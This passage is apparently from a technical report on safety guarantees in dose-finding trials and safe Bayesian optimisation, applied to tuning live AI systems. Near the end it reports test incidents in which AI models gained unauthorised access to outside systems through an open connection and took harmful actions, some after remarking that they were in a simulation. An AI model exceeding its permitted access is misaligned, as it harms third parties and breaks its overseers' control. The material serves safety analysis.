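- Targeted error tests combinations with uncertain toxicity near the limit. Its score is *s*_h exp(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the number of standard deviations between the predicted toxicity and the limit.
- The entropy rule favours the combination whose results are expected to do most to settle which combinations are within the limit.

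Targeted error and the entropy rule ignore efficacy when assigning participants, but the final choice still depends on it.

The knowledge gradient scores a combination by how much testing it is expected to improve the final choice. Suppose combination A is the current choice, with a predicted efficacy of 5. Combination B has a predicted efficacy of 8 but fails the toxicity check. If testing a third combination, C, has a 40% chance of producing results that let B pass, the expected efficacy of the final choice rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, so C scores 6.2 − 5 = 1.2. The full calculation also allows for changes in the efficacy predictions.

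The score can be negative. Suppose instead that B already passes, and that trying it has a 30% chance of making it fail. The expected efficacy of the final choice then falls from 8 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, so trying B scores −0.9. The knowledge gradient can therefore discourage trials that might show the current favourite to be too toxic. This may be partly why it often ends above the limit, though the simulations do not test this.

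| Acquisition function | Participants above the limit | Final choices above the limit | Interruptions prevented per hour by the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained expected improvement | 15.10% | 10.50% | 6.72 |
| Knowledge gradient | 17.92% | 18.80% | 7.46 |
| Targeted error | 27.08% | 11.85% | 7.36 |
| Entropy rule | 22.42% | 18.65% | 8.02 |

These are averages over both patient groups and all five tolerances. The entropy rule led to the most effective final choices even though it doesn't use efficacy to assign participants. Wang and Love suggest that learning more about toxicity may let more highly effective combinations qualify at the end.

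The acquisition function mattered less when the tolerance was strict. With a tolerance of 0.5, the knowledge gradient ended above the limit 13 percentage points more often than constrained expected improvement did, and its choices prevented 1.19 more interruptions an hour. With a tolerance of 0.1, the differences were 2.75 percentage points and 0.17 interruptions an hour.

But the strict tolerance made it harder to find the best combination. Depending on the acquisition function, 17% to 25% of trials chose the best acceptable combination at a tolerance of 0.5, and 5.5% to 10% did at a tolerance of 0.1. These figures are far below the 77% and 48% that Willard and Golchi report for almost the same problem. Their trials were larger, shared information between the groups and had no tolerance to satisfy. They also started from prior means chosen to suit the simulated surfaces, whereas Wang and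 Love used the same prior mean for every combination. The comparison does not show how much each difference mattered, but a team without such good prior knowledge should expect results closer to Wang and Love's.

A final choice could pass the toxicity check and still exceed the limit. On another response surface, which Wang and Love loosely based on the MARIPOSA results, every final choice under two of the acquisition functions passed the check. The knowledge gradient's final choice was still above the limit in 20.40% of trials, compared with 0.20% for constrained expected improvement.

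A failure rate of 20% is consistent with the check working as intended because, averaged over the five tolerances, the check accepts an excess probability of up to 30%. The best acceptable combination on that surface also lies exactly at the limit, so a search that favours efficacy more strongly is more likely to end up just beyond it. A sponsor therefore can't use the tolerance alone to estimate how often a design will lead to a harmful final choice, and has to simulate the whole design.

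### Harm during the search and harm afterwards

Wang and Love conclude that studies should report harm during the search and harm from the final choice separately, alongside efficacy. A combined figure would hide a decision about who bears the risk.

Which method exposes fewer people overall can depend on how many receive the chosen combination after the trial. The knowledge gradient put about 3.3 fewer of the 36 participants on combinations above the limit than targeted error did, but its final choice was 6.95 percentage points more likely to be above the limit. If *N* people later receive the chosen combination before anyone notices the problem, the expected number of extra people exposed is 0.0695*N*. Once *N* reaches 48, this exceeds the 3.3 participants spared during the trial.

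A widely used AI system could pass that number within seconds of adopting a new setting. For such a system, a search that exposes a few more test users may be better overall if it makes a harmful final choice less likely. This argument is strongest when the test users have agreed to take part and someone is watching for harm. It is weaker if staff will keep testing the chosen setting before wide release, because they may catch a harmful choice then. Counting exposures also ignores how far above the limit each one was.

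Early stopping also complicates the comparison, because a design that often stops can look safer simply by making fewer choices. In Wang and Love's simulations with a stopping rule and a tolerance of 0.1, 4.50% of all trials using the knowledge gradient ended with a choice above the limit, compared with 5.41% of those that ended with any choice. A report should therefore give both percentages and the share of trials that stopped.

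Early stopping can also lower the number of participants above the limit, since a shorter trial exposes fewer people, but it does not explain the largest differences. With a tolerance of 0.3, few trials stopped early, and an average of 3.8 participants per trial were above the limit under constrained expected improvement, compared with 11.0 under targeted error.

Some of the rankings depend on how noisy the designers assume the toxicity scores are. Wang and Love repeated the simulations with the assumed standard deviation set to half and to twice its true value. The knowledge gradient ended above the limit more often than constrained expected improvement in every case, but its ranking against the entropy rule reversed in several. When the assumed standard deviation was twice the true value, the knowledge gradient ended above the limit less often than the entropy rule after 40 or 80 observations.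 Anyone choosing between acquisition functions should therefore simulate them under several noise levels.

### Patients who react differently

Chien and colleagues developed SAFE-T (Safe Allocation for Exploration of Treatments) for known groups, such as men and women, that may respond differently to the same dose. It links the groups' Gaussian processes, so results from one group inform the estimates for the others to a degree set in advance.

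In the main simulations, the first three of 51 participants take the lowest dose. Until the fifteenth participant, SAFE-T mainly explores. It assigns the highest dose that passes the safety check if nobody in the participant's group has tried it. Otherwise, it assigns the safe dose with the most uncertain toxicity. It can raise the dose by only one level at a time. After the fifteenth participant, it assigns the safe dose with the highest expected improvement in efficacy.

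Chien and colleagues prove that, with a probability of about 1 − δ, every dose assigned after the initial phase is within the limit, assuming that the GP prior is correct and a normal approximation is accurate. The proof divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the remaining patients. For δ = 5% and 48 patients, the allowed failure probability for each assignment is 0.05/48, or about 0.1%. This is so strict that, with a uniform prior and a 30% limit, 19 patients in a row would have to tolerate a dose before it became admissible.

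The simulations used a tolerance far higher than this. Chien and colleagues tuned the safety setting by hand, to a value that corresponds to a tolerance of 42%. Dividing up the failure probability guarantees nothing at that level, since 48 assignments at 42% each add up to far more than 100%. The good simulation results are evidence for the hand-tuned design, but they don't show that the version with the guarantee would work in a small trial.

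Chien and colleagues compared SAFE-T with the 3+3 rule, the CRM and an earlier machine-learning method for patient groups. SAFE-T had the lowest or a comparable rate of wrong final doses in 16 of 18 scenarios, and the fewest or a comparable number of assignments to doses above the limit in 16. The 3+3 rule exposed fewer patients to such doses in some scenarios, partly because it often stopped early. The comparison of benefits favours SAFE-T because neither the 3+3 rule nor the CRM uses efficacy data or chooses separate doses for different groups.

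Further tests removed one part of SAFE-T at a time. Without the exploration stage, slightly fewer patients received doses above the limit, but more of the final choices were wrong. A single GP for all patients did worse on most measures and left larger differences in safety between groups. Separate GPs for each group did almost as well as the linked ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from distinguishing the groups rather than from linking their GPs.

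The distinction matters most when the more sensitive group is small. In a scenario where one group had more toxicity at every dose, Chien and colleagues varied that group's share of participants from 15% upwards. SAFE-T rarely assigned either group a dose above the limit, whatever the share. The 3+3 rule and the CRM gave the sensitive group such doses far more often than the other group. For an AI system, SAFE-T would help only if the team identified the relevant groups before the search and could tell which group each user belonged to.

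### A limit on the average

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), a method designed to help as many trial participants as possible while keeping the average toxicity across the whole trial within the limit with high probability. It estimates toxicity with a one-parameter curve instead of a Gaussian process, and makes no assumption about how efficacy changes with dose.

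A limit on the average risk allows some patients to receive very toxic doses as long as enough others receive mild ones. If half the patients have a 5% risk of a DLT and half have a 55% risk, the average is 30%, which satisfies a 35% limit.

A weakness of limiting the average DLT rate is that a trial can meet the limit while giving many patients doses that exceed it. Shen and colleagues simulated six doses with DLT rates of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%, and set the limit at 35%. Under SEEDA, about 17% of patients received one of the two doses above the limit, although the average DLT rate implied by the assignments was only 20%. Independent Thompson sampling, which ignored toxicity when assigning doses, gave about 46% of patients one of those two doses, and its average DLT rate of about 32% was still within the limit.

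SEEDA also begins by giving each dose, including the most toxic, to a patient or cohort before it applies any safety rule. Chien and colleagues argue that a trial cannot do this in practice. After this start-up phase, SEEDA subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each dose's estimated toxicity when deciding which doses are admissible, so a dose stays available until the data rule it out. Overdose control instead bars a dose until the evidence supports trying it. Shen and colleagues do prove that the expected number of assignments above the limit stays below a fixed bound however long the trial runs, but this is more reassuring in a very large trial than in one with 30 patients.

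Of SEEDA's final choices, 4.4% were above the limit, whereas 17% of patients received doses above it during the search. The other choices were split almost evenly between the third and fourth doses, which were equally effective, although the fourth was more toxic. A version designed for drugs whose efficacy levels off chose the third dose 86.6% of the time, and none of its final choices were above the limit. The simulations were much larger than an ordinary early trial, and the main set-up used 300 cohorts of three patients.

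### What the simulations leave out

Wang and Love's main figures for participants above the limit exclude the four initial observations, a tenth of each trial. The initial doses were scattered across the whole range, so some may have been above the limit. A real trial would need a safe way to collect these observations. The models were also given the true amount of noise in the outcomes, except in separate tests of that assumption, and were given every result before the next assignment.

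Every scenario in Wang and Love's study contained at least one acceptable combination, and every trial that ran to the end had to choose one. On one surface, between 17% and 42% of trials ended with no combination passing the final toxicity check, and the design then chose the one that came closest. A real search should be able to recommend nothing or keep the current setting. The study also set no minimum useful level of efficacy, so a trial could recommend a combination that was safe but did very little.

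Wang and Love measured toxicity by an average score, as did Willard and Golchi. A combination can have an acceptable average and still occasionally cause a life-threatening reaction, so Wang and Love say a clinical trial would need separate rules for serious side effects. The simulations also left out patients who drop out and independent monitors who can halt a trial. Willard and Golchi assumed the two patient groups were equally common and joined at the same rate. They expect unequal groups to make the search less reliable.

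Teams can check some of these assumptions for their own problem before exposing anyone. They could simulate their harm limits and stopping rules with Wang and Love's Python package, dose-combination-bo, which runs all four acquisition functions. The simulations should include a case in which every setting is too harmful.

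## What a safety guarantee promises and what it assumes

A mathematical guarantee covers every harm curve that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a simulation shows only how a design performs on the curves someone chose to simulate. Clinical overdose control and safe search in machine learning both come with guarantees, usually written as a small probability, but they limit different things. A clinical tolerance limits the average number of cohorts treated above the harm limit, while most safe-search algorithms are designed never to exceed that limit.

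### Three cohorts out of twelve

Suppose a trial has twelve cohorts and a tolerance of 0.25. Each time the doctors choose a dose, the probability, given the results so far, that it is above the harm limit is at most 0.25. If the model and the prior are right, the expected number of cohorts above the limit is at most 12 × 0.25 = 3, because expected values add even when one cohort's results affect the next cohort's dose.

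"Right" means that, over many trials, doses given a 25% probability of exceeding the limit exceed it a quarter of the time. EWOC always picks the highest dose that its tolerance allows, so the expected number of doses above the limit will be close to three. Raising the tolerance during the trial raises the total. If it starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.05 per cohort until it reaches 0.5, the twelve tolerances add up to 5.25.

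Three cohorts above the limit is an average over many trials, so a single trial can have more. If the doctors learned almost nothing from the results, a quarter of trials might have all twelve cohorts above the limit and the rest none. If each cohort instead had an independent 25% chance of being above the limit, 97% of trials would have at least one that was.

To keep the chance of even one such cohort below 5%, the doctors could divide the 5% among the twelve cohorts, as the SAFE-T proof does among patients. The tolerance for each cohort would then be about 0.4%. With a 30% limit and a uniform prior, a dose would become admissible only after 15 patients in a row had tolerated it.

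### How SafeOpt searches

The best-known algorithm designed to avoid all unsafe trials is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The original version uses a single score, such as a patient's comfort, to measure both benefit and safety, and this score must never fall below a threshold *h*. Later versions model benefit and safety separately.

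The algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant *L*, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings.

1. Start with at least one setting that people already know is safe.
2. Fit a GP and calculate an interval for the score at every setting, from β standard deviations below the prediction to β above it. Keep only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so that intervals never widen.
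3. Update the safe set. A new setting joins if the lower end of the interval at some safe setting, minus *L* times the distance between the two, is at least *h*.
4. Find the potential maximisers, which are safe settings that might still have the best score. The upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
5. Find the potential expanders, which are safe settings where a good enough result would add new settings to the safe set.
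6. Try the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval, then go back to step 2.

Suppose the score must stay above 50 and can change by at most 10 points per position on a dial. If the interval at position 3 runs from 65 to 80, every position up to 4.5 is safe, because the score can fall by at most 15 points over that distance. If the true score at position 3 were 80, the safe set would reach position 6. Position 3 is therefore a potential expander, even if we have no further interest in its own score.

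Without step 5, a search can stop too early. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. On some simulated curves the simpler rule got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, so it never found the better settings beyond that edge.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried is safe and the search eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best setting it can safely reach. This probability covers only the noise in the results, so the guarantee applies separately to each curve that meets the assumptions. The clinical calculation also averages over the curves in the prior, so a tolerance of 0.25 can hold on average even if a trial of an unusually toxic drug gives most of its cohorts doses above the limit.

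The experiments were less demanding than the theorem. In one, which replayed 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, SafeOpt chose very few configurations that gave too weak a response. But Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to those same stimulations, which nobody can do before a first search.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the starting set is safe, the Lipschitz constant is correct, the noise averages zero and stays within a known bound, and the norm of the true curve has a known upper bound.

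The norm measures how large and how rough a curve is, relative to the kernel, in a single number. For a sum of kernel bumps, *f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), the squared norm is ΣΣ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). If the prior variance is 1, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and so do a hundred bumps of height 1 spaced far apart. An engineer might be able to say how fast harm can rise, but few could say whether the harm curve's norm is 5 or 50.

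The norm bound helps to determine β, the number of standard deviations in each direction. In the original paper,

β² = 2*B* + 300 γ ln³(*t*/δ)

where *B* bounds the squared norm, *t* is the number of the trial, and γ is the most that *t* trials could reveal about the curve. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a δ of 1%, γ is 2.3 for the first trial, and β comes to about 260 even without the norm term. An interval of 260 standard deviations each way would hardly ever certify a new setting.

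### What happens when engineers take shortcuts

Almost everyone who has used SafeOpt in practice has replaced the formula for β with a fixed value, such as 2, 3 or 4, which means the safety proof no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues could not find any earlier implementation that used the proven value. Fixed values have often worked on real machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that safe versions of Bayesian optimisation have been part of control engineering and robotics since 2016.

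Fiedler and colleagues first checked the intervals alone to see how much this matters. They generated 100 curves with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the true curve left its interval at one or more points in 27% of cases. This probably overstates the danger, because they drew the data from a quarter of the range but checked the intervals across all of it, and a curve with a norm of 10 can easily go beyond two standard deviations where there are no data.

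The searches themselves are better evidence. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of 100 curves, with 20 trials per run. The curves again had a norm of 10. The last row of the table shows Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), the paper's replacement for SafeOpt. LoSBO needs no norm bound. Final performance is how far the search progressed from the safety threshold towards the best score.

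| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, on the worst curve | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
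| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

In the second row, the average of 0.86% is below the 1% the team had set for δ, but on one curve more than one run in eight was unsafe. A reviewer should ask for the worst case because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every curve, and someone tuning a real system has only one curve.

Setting a very high norm bound as a precaution doesn't solve the problem. These runs used the newer formula, in which β is the norm bound plus a noise term, so a bound of 20 extends every interval at least 20 standard deviations in each direction. More than two thirds of the searches with that bound never left their starting point. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently derive a norm bound from the kind of knowledge engineers have.

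### A limit on slope instead

LoSBO keeps the GP for choosing among safe settings but takes it out of the safety check. If a trial at *x* gives a score *y*, and the noise is never larger than *E*, then a setting *x*′ is safe when

*y* − *E* − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and the true score at *x*′ can be lower than the one at *x* by at most *L* times the distance between them. These two bounds prove that no trial is unsafe if *L* and *E* are correct, whatever the kernel, length-scale or β. A bad GP can still waste trials.

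LoSBO's row of zeros was certain in advance because Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true curves and added 10%, so it is not evidence of safety in practice. The experiment does show that LoSBO found good settings more often than SafeOpt. In real use, *L* has to come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. If the estimate is half the true value, the search takes steps up to twice as long as it should.

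*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm, which is fair when both have to come from data. But a Lipschitz constant has a plain meaning, so outsiders can challenge it. A reviewer can ask why harm could not rise by more than 10 points between two neighbouring settings, and look for a case where it did.

The noise assumption fails when harm is a yes-or-no outcome. Even at a dose with a 90% DLT rate, a cohort of three patients may have no DLTs, which puts the observed rate 90 percentage points below the true one. *E* would have to be at least that large to cover the worst case, and LoSBO could then never certify any dose as safe. In its exact form, LoSBO is therefore useless for counting DLTs in small cohorts.

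Large batches offer a way round this if the team accepts a small chance of failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the harm rate observed in *n* independent sessions is more than *E* below the true rate is at most exp(−2*nE*²). For an *E* of 5 percentage points and a failure probability of 0.1%, *n* is 1,382. Suppose the harm limit is 10%, a batch of that size shows 3%, and harm can rise by at most 10 points per unit of the dial. The true rate is then very probably below 8%, so the next setting can be up to 0.2 units away. A cancer trial could never recruit that many patients for each batch, but a busy AI service could collect that many sessions quickly. The bound relies on the team detecting every harm in those sessions.

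### Weaker assumptions, weaker promises

Several newer methods try to avoid assumptions that nobody can check, and most of them therefore guarantee something different. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm during the search and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues' *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), points out that guarantees of this kind average over possible curves. In that respect they are closer to the clinical calculation than to SafeOpt's theorem.

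That paper replaces the norm with a model that can generate random curves. The algorithm draws many curves that fit the results so far, then takes the lowest and highest values at each setting as its interval. If the model includes sudden jumps, the intervals include them too. In one example, the standard theory required 21,338 curves, while a method that first checks how many curves determine the interval stopped after 1,877. The team used the algorithm to tune the controller of a real swinging pendulum in 20 trials, none of them unsafe.

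However, the guarantee covers each trial separately. With the 10% failure probability in these experiments, up to two in 20 trials could be unsafe on average, as with a clinical tolerance of 0.1. The guarantee also holds only if the true curve behaves like one more draw from the model. Including jumps in the model doesn't help if the real jump is larger than any of them.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) relaxes two standard assumptions about noise: that very large errors are rare, and that noise is equally strong at every setting. Its algorithm simulates errors from a noise model that may break both assumptions, and uses the largest simulated error as the noise bound. With one measured quantity and the probabilities chosen in the paper, it takes 71 simulated errors for the first trial and 128 for the twentieth. The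 algorithm still requires a known norm.

The theorem is meant to guarantee that the whole run is safe with at least a chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments. But the proof bounds the noise in each trial separately, and if each trial has a 10% chance of exceeding its bound, 20 independent trials will all stay within bounds only 12% of the time. The intervals depend on the total noise, so one large error does not necessarily invalidate them, but the proof does not include that argument. The comparison with older methods is also uneven. In the test with occasional very large errors, Tokmak and colleagues gave the older method a noise level of 0.00001, although the true noise had a scale of 0.1 halfway along the range. The older method's unsafe trials may therefore be due more to that setting than to the shape of the noise.

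Conformal methods give up the aim of zero violations and control their rate instead. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) took this approach in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, with a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the harm curve. The idea is to adjust the search's caution after every trial. In a simplified version, let *c* be the number of standard deviations that must separate the predicted harm from the limit before the search will try a setting. With a target violation rate α and a step size η,

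- after a violation, *c* goes up by η(1 − α), and
- after a safe trial, *c* goes down by ηα.

Adding up these changes over *T* trials shows that the number of violations is α*T* + (total change in *c*)/η. If the search returns to a known safe setting whenever *c* passes a ceiling, *c* cannot end far above it, which limits the number of violations. With α = 0.1, 100 trials, η = 0.5, a starting value of 2 and a ceiling of 4, there can be at most 14 violations.

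This argument assumes nothing about the GP, because the search corrects itself in response to the violations it causes. However, nothing limits how severe those violations are or prevents them from all happening at the beginning. The search also needs prompt feedback on whether each trial was a violation. Conformal control therefore suits harms that people can detect quickly and repair.

### Stuck in the first safe region

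Even when its assumptions hold, SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can safely reach. Suppose settings 0 to 3 and 6 to 10 on a dial are safe, and those in between are harmful. A search that starts at 1 and relies on a correct Lipschitz constant will never cross the gap. To certify setting 7, it would need a score at some setting from 0 to 3 high enough to stay above the threshold at 7 even if it fell as fast as the constant allows. Such a score would also guarantee that setting 5 is safe, but setting 5 is harmful, so no such score can exist. With several parameters, the search may be able to go around the harmful region.

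One way to search both sides of an unsafe region is to start with safe settings on each side. Data from a similar system can supply these settings. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) simulated the tuning of mobile phone antennas, where testing one setting in a real network can take a day. Their algorithm finds the most similar antenna and copies ten of its data points into the GP. In one example, this produced three separate safe regions before the search began.

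The safety of the new regions then depends on how similar the two antennas are. The algorithm estimates this similarity by comparing how they behave on a different parameter, such as beam width when the team wants to tune beam tilt. That worked in the simulations, but a wrong match could lead the algorithm to certify as safe a harmful region that an ordinary search would never have entered.

A gap between safe settings cannot occur if harm always rises with the setting. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) use this in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, which gives drug trials as one motivating example. They assume that harm rises with one parameter, *s*, and that *s* = 0 is safe whatever the values of the other parameters. For each combination of those values, the safe settings then run from *s* = 0 up to a single boundary. The search can reach the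 best safe setting anywhere in the range, and it can drop combinations that could not be best even at their boundary. Over time, the average benefit lost by exploring shrinks towards zero, so both trial participants and later patients gain.

These results still need norm bounds, and the assumption about zero is stronger than it sounds. If *s* is the dose of one drug and the other parameter is the dose of a second, the assumption requires every dose of the second drug to be safe on its own. The same problem arises when a team tunes an AI feature with an off switch alongside other parameters, because turning the feature off does not make every value of the other parameters safe.

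Even for a single drug, a dose of zero may be safe only from some harms. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses a zero dose of insulin as the safe fallback for people with type 1 diabetes at mealtimes. This cannot cause low blood sugar, the only harm in the paper's safety constraint, but it leaves blood sugar high after the meal. In a simulation of ten patients over 630 meals, glucose fell slightly below the limit five times and never reached a severe low. A team that calls a starting point safe therefore needs to list the harms it is safe from.

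### A bound on the harm from one AI action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to single actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI system acts, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail holds a posterior over theories. Each theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world works and gives its own probability of harm from the action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail looks for one that is both plausible and pessimistic.

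The bound for data that need not be independent uses a fact about Bayesian updating. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability, however long the data keep coming. In slightly simplified form, it follows that

harm probability under the true theory ≤ the highest harm probability under any theory with a posterior of at least δ × (prior of the true theory)

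If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ were 5%, any theory with a posterior probability of at least 1 in 20,000 would count. Here is an invented example with three theories and a harm limit of 5%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.99% | 1% |
| C | 0.01% | 60% |

The excess probability is 0.01%, so overdose control would allow the action at any ordinary tolerance. The average harm probability is 0.2%. But theory C has a posterior of 1 in 10,000, which is above the cut-off, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action.

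The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The true theory must be among those the guardrail considers, with a prior above zero, and the set of theories must be countable. The posterior must be exact, which no one can calculate for a rich set of theories about the world. The guardrail's designers must also guess the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is, and define harm precisely enough for every theory to predict it. A more cautious guess makes the guardrail take account of more pessimistic theories, until it blocks almost everything. For independent, identically distributed data, the paper has a version of the guarantee that doesn't need this guess, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

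### Matching the guarantee to the harm

When harm is recoverable, a limit on the expected number of violations is usually enough, because people can treat or compensate those affected, and the total harm grows with the number of violations. The team can then set the tolerance by comparing how bad a violation is with how bad a missed opportunity is. Before agreeing to a tolerance, the team should multiply it by the planned number of trials to find how many violations it allows on average. An AI service that tries a new setting every day at a tolerance of 0.05 could expect to spend up to 18 days a year above the harm limit. If violations are easy to see, conformal control can add protection against a wrong model.

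When one violation could kill someone or leak data that nobody can get back, a search needs a limit on the probability of any violation in the whole run, rather than a guarantee about the average. This requires less extra data than one might expect. To keep the chance of a violation in a year of daily changes below 1%, the service would need a tolerance of about 0.003% for each change. With a 5% harm limit and a uniform prior, the number of harmless sessions required at a setting rises from 58 to 204.

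The assumptions are a much bigger obstacle. An untried setting has no such sessions, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring settings, through an assumed kernel or Lipschitz constant. If there is a 1% chance that this link is badly wrong, a calculated excess probability of 0.003% means very little. More data from settings already known to be safe may not reveal the mistake.

When harm would be irreversible, a guarantee like LoSBO's is therefore the better choice, since it makes few assumptions and people outside the team can check them. The team should provide written evidence for each assumption. If it can't defend a limit on how fast harm could rise, it should confine the search to a sandbox and leave the live system at a setting with a long record of safe use.

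## Setting up the search for an AI system

Overdose control slows a search, so it is worth using only if the trials themselves can hurt someone. A team can often tune an AI system on stored or simulated sessions that no user sees. A bad trial then wastes little more than the time spent grading its output, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation is enough.

### Does the search have to be live?

A team can decide by asking two questions:

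1. Could a trial affect a person, an account or a computer system outside the test?
2. Could the team learn the same thing in a sealed environment, with no route to real users or systems?

Overdose control is necessary when trials can affect people outside the project and the question can't be answered in a sealed environment. This is often true of live experiments on users, staged releases and tests with internet access. A staged release limits how many people get a setting by giving a new version to 1% of users, then 5%, and so on, but overdose control is often still needed to limit the probability that the setting is too harmful.

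Someone has to check that the environment is actually sealed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Over seven runs, they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

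The harm was also easy to overlook. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It learned of a fourth, from January, only after staff found more transcripts in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Before the first trial, a team should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and log every outgoing connection from then on.

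Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A test like this needs a harm limit that covers people outside the test, even though they are not users.

Sealed tests also have limits as evidence. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. A setting that fails a sealed test should not be tried outside it, but the model may still do harm in real use with a setting that passes.

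### Which settings behave like a dose

A drug dose is an exact number, toxicity usually rises with the dose, and doctors know a low dose that is probably safe. AI settings share these properties to different degrees. The table shows how a team might define the search for five such settings.

| Setting | A higher dose means | Cohort | Harm event | Safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold | Riskier replies get through | Sessions with different users | A harmful reply reaches the user | Current threshold |
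| Steering strength | A stronger push on the model's internal activity | Sessions with different users | A harmful or dangerously garbled reply | Strength of zero |
| Share of new training data | More new examples in the mix | Sessions with one retrained model | A harmful reply | Old model |
| Penalty for departing from the old model | A smaller penalty | Sessions with one retrained model | A harmful reply | Old model |
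| Range of permitted actions | More actions without approval | Tasks for different customers | An action that staff have to reverse | Read-only access |

Each safe start still needs a record of real use that puts it within the harm limit.

The filter threshold has the most predictable effect on harm. A filter scores each reply for risk and blocks it if the score reaches a cut-off. Any reply that passes at a cut-off of 0.5 also passes at 0.8, so for the same replies, raising the cut-off can never reduce the number of harmful ones that get through. A live search is rarely necessary, because the team can score a stored set of replies once and count what each cut-off would have let through. A live trial mainly adds information about how people react to a blocked reply, such as whether they rephrase a dangerous request until a reply passes.

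Steering adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by a strength, to the model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. At a strength of zero the model is unchanged. Harm need not rise steadily with strength, because a moderate strength might make an assistant more careful and a high one might garble its answers. A GP therefore suits this setting better than the CRM's rising curve.

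In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) provide something close to a dose–response curve for harmful training data. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-labelling task and replaced a growing share of them with harmful question-and-answer pairs. They measured how many of 700 dangerous test prompts drew a harmful reply.

| Harmful share of the training examples | Prompts that drew a harmful reply |
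|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.0% |
| 5% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 43.7% |
| 25% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 54.6% |

Harm kept rising with the share of harmful examples, as it usually does with the dose of a drug, but it rose fastest at the start. Going from no training to a 5% share added 7.5 points, and going from 5% to 50% added another 12.1. Some of the first jump may be due to the training itself rather than the harmful examples. Either way, a search that moved up in equal steps would take its riskiest step first. Harm also varied between training runs with the same share, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points. A team should therefore check each retrained model, even if an earlier model with the same share was safe.

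The penalty for departing from the old model is a less direct dose. During training, it discourages replies that the old model would have been unlikely to give, but the same penalty can leave one model much further from the old one than another. The distance measured after training would be a more reliable dose. However, the average distance can be small even when the model has changed a lot on a few dangerous topics. If replies to 5% of safety prompts get much worse and the rest stay the same, the average barely moves.

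Sets of permitted actions are nested, as filter cut-offs are, because an assistant with more permissions can still do everything it could before. But a single new permission can make a new kind of harm possible, as the open internet connection did in Anthropic's tests. A GP is well suited to a quantity such as a spending limit but poorly suited to a list that runs from reading files to sending payments, because good results with reading files are almost no evidence about sending payments.

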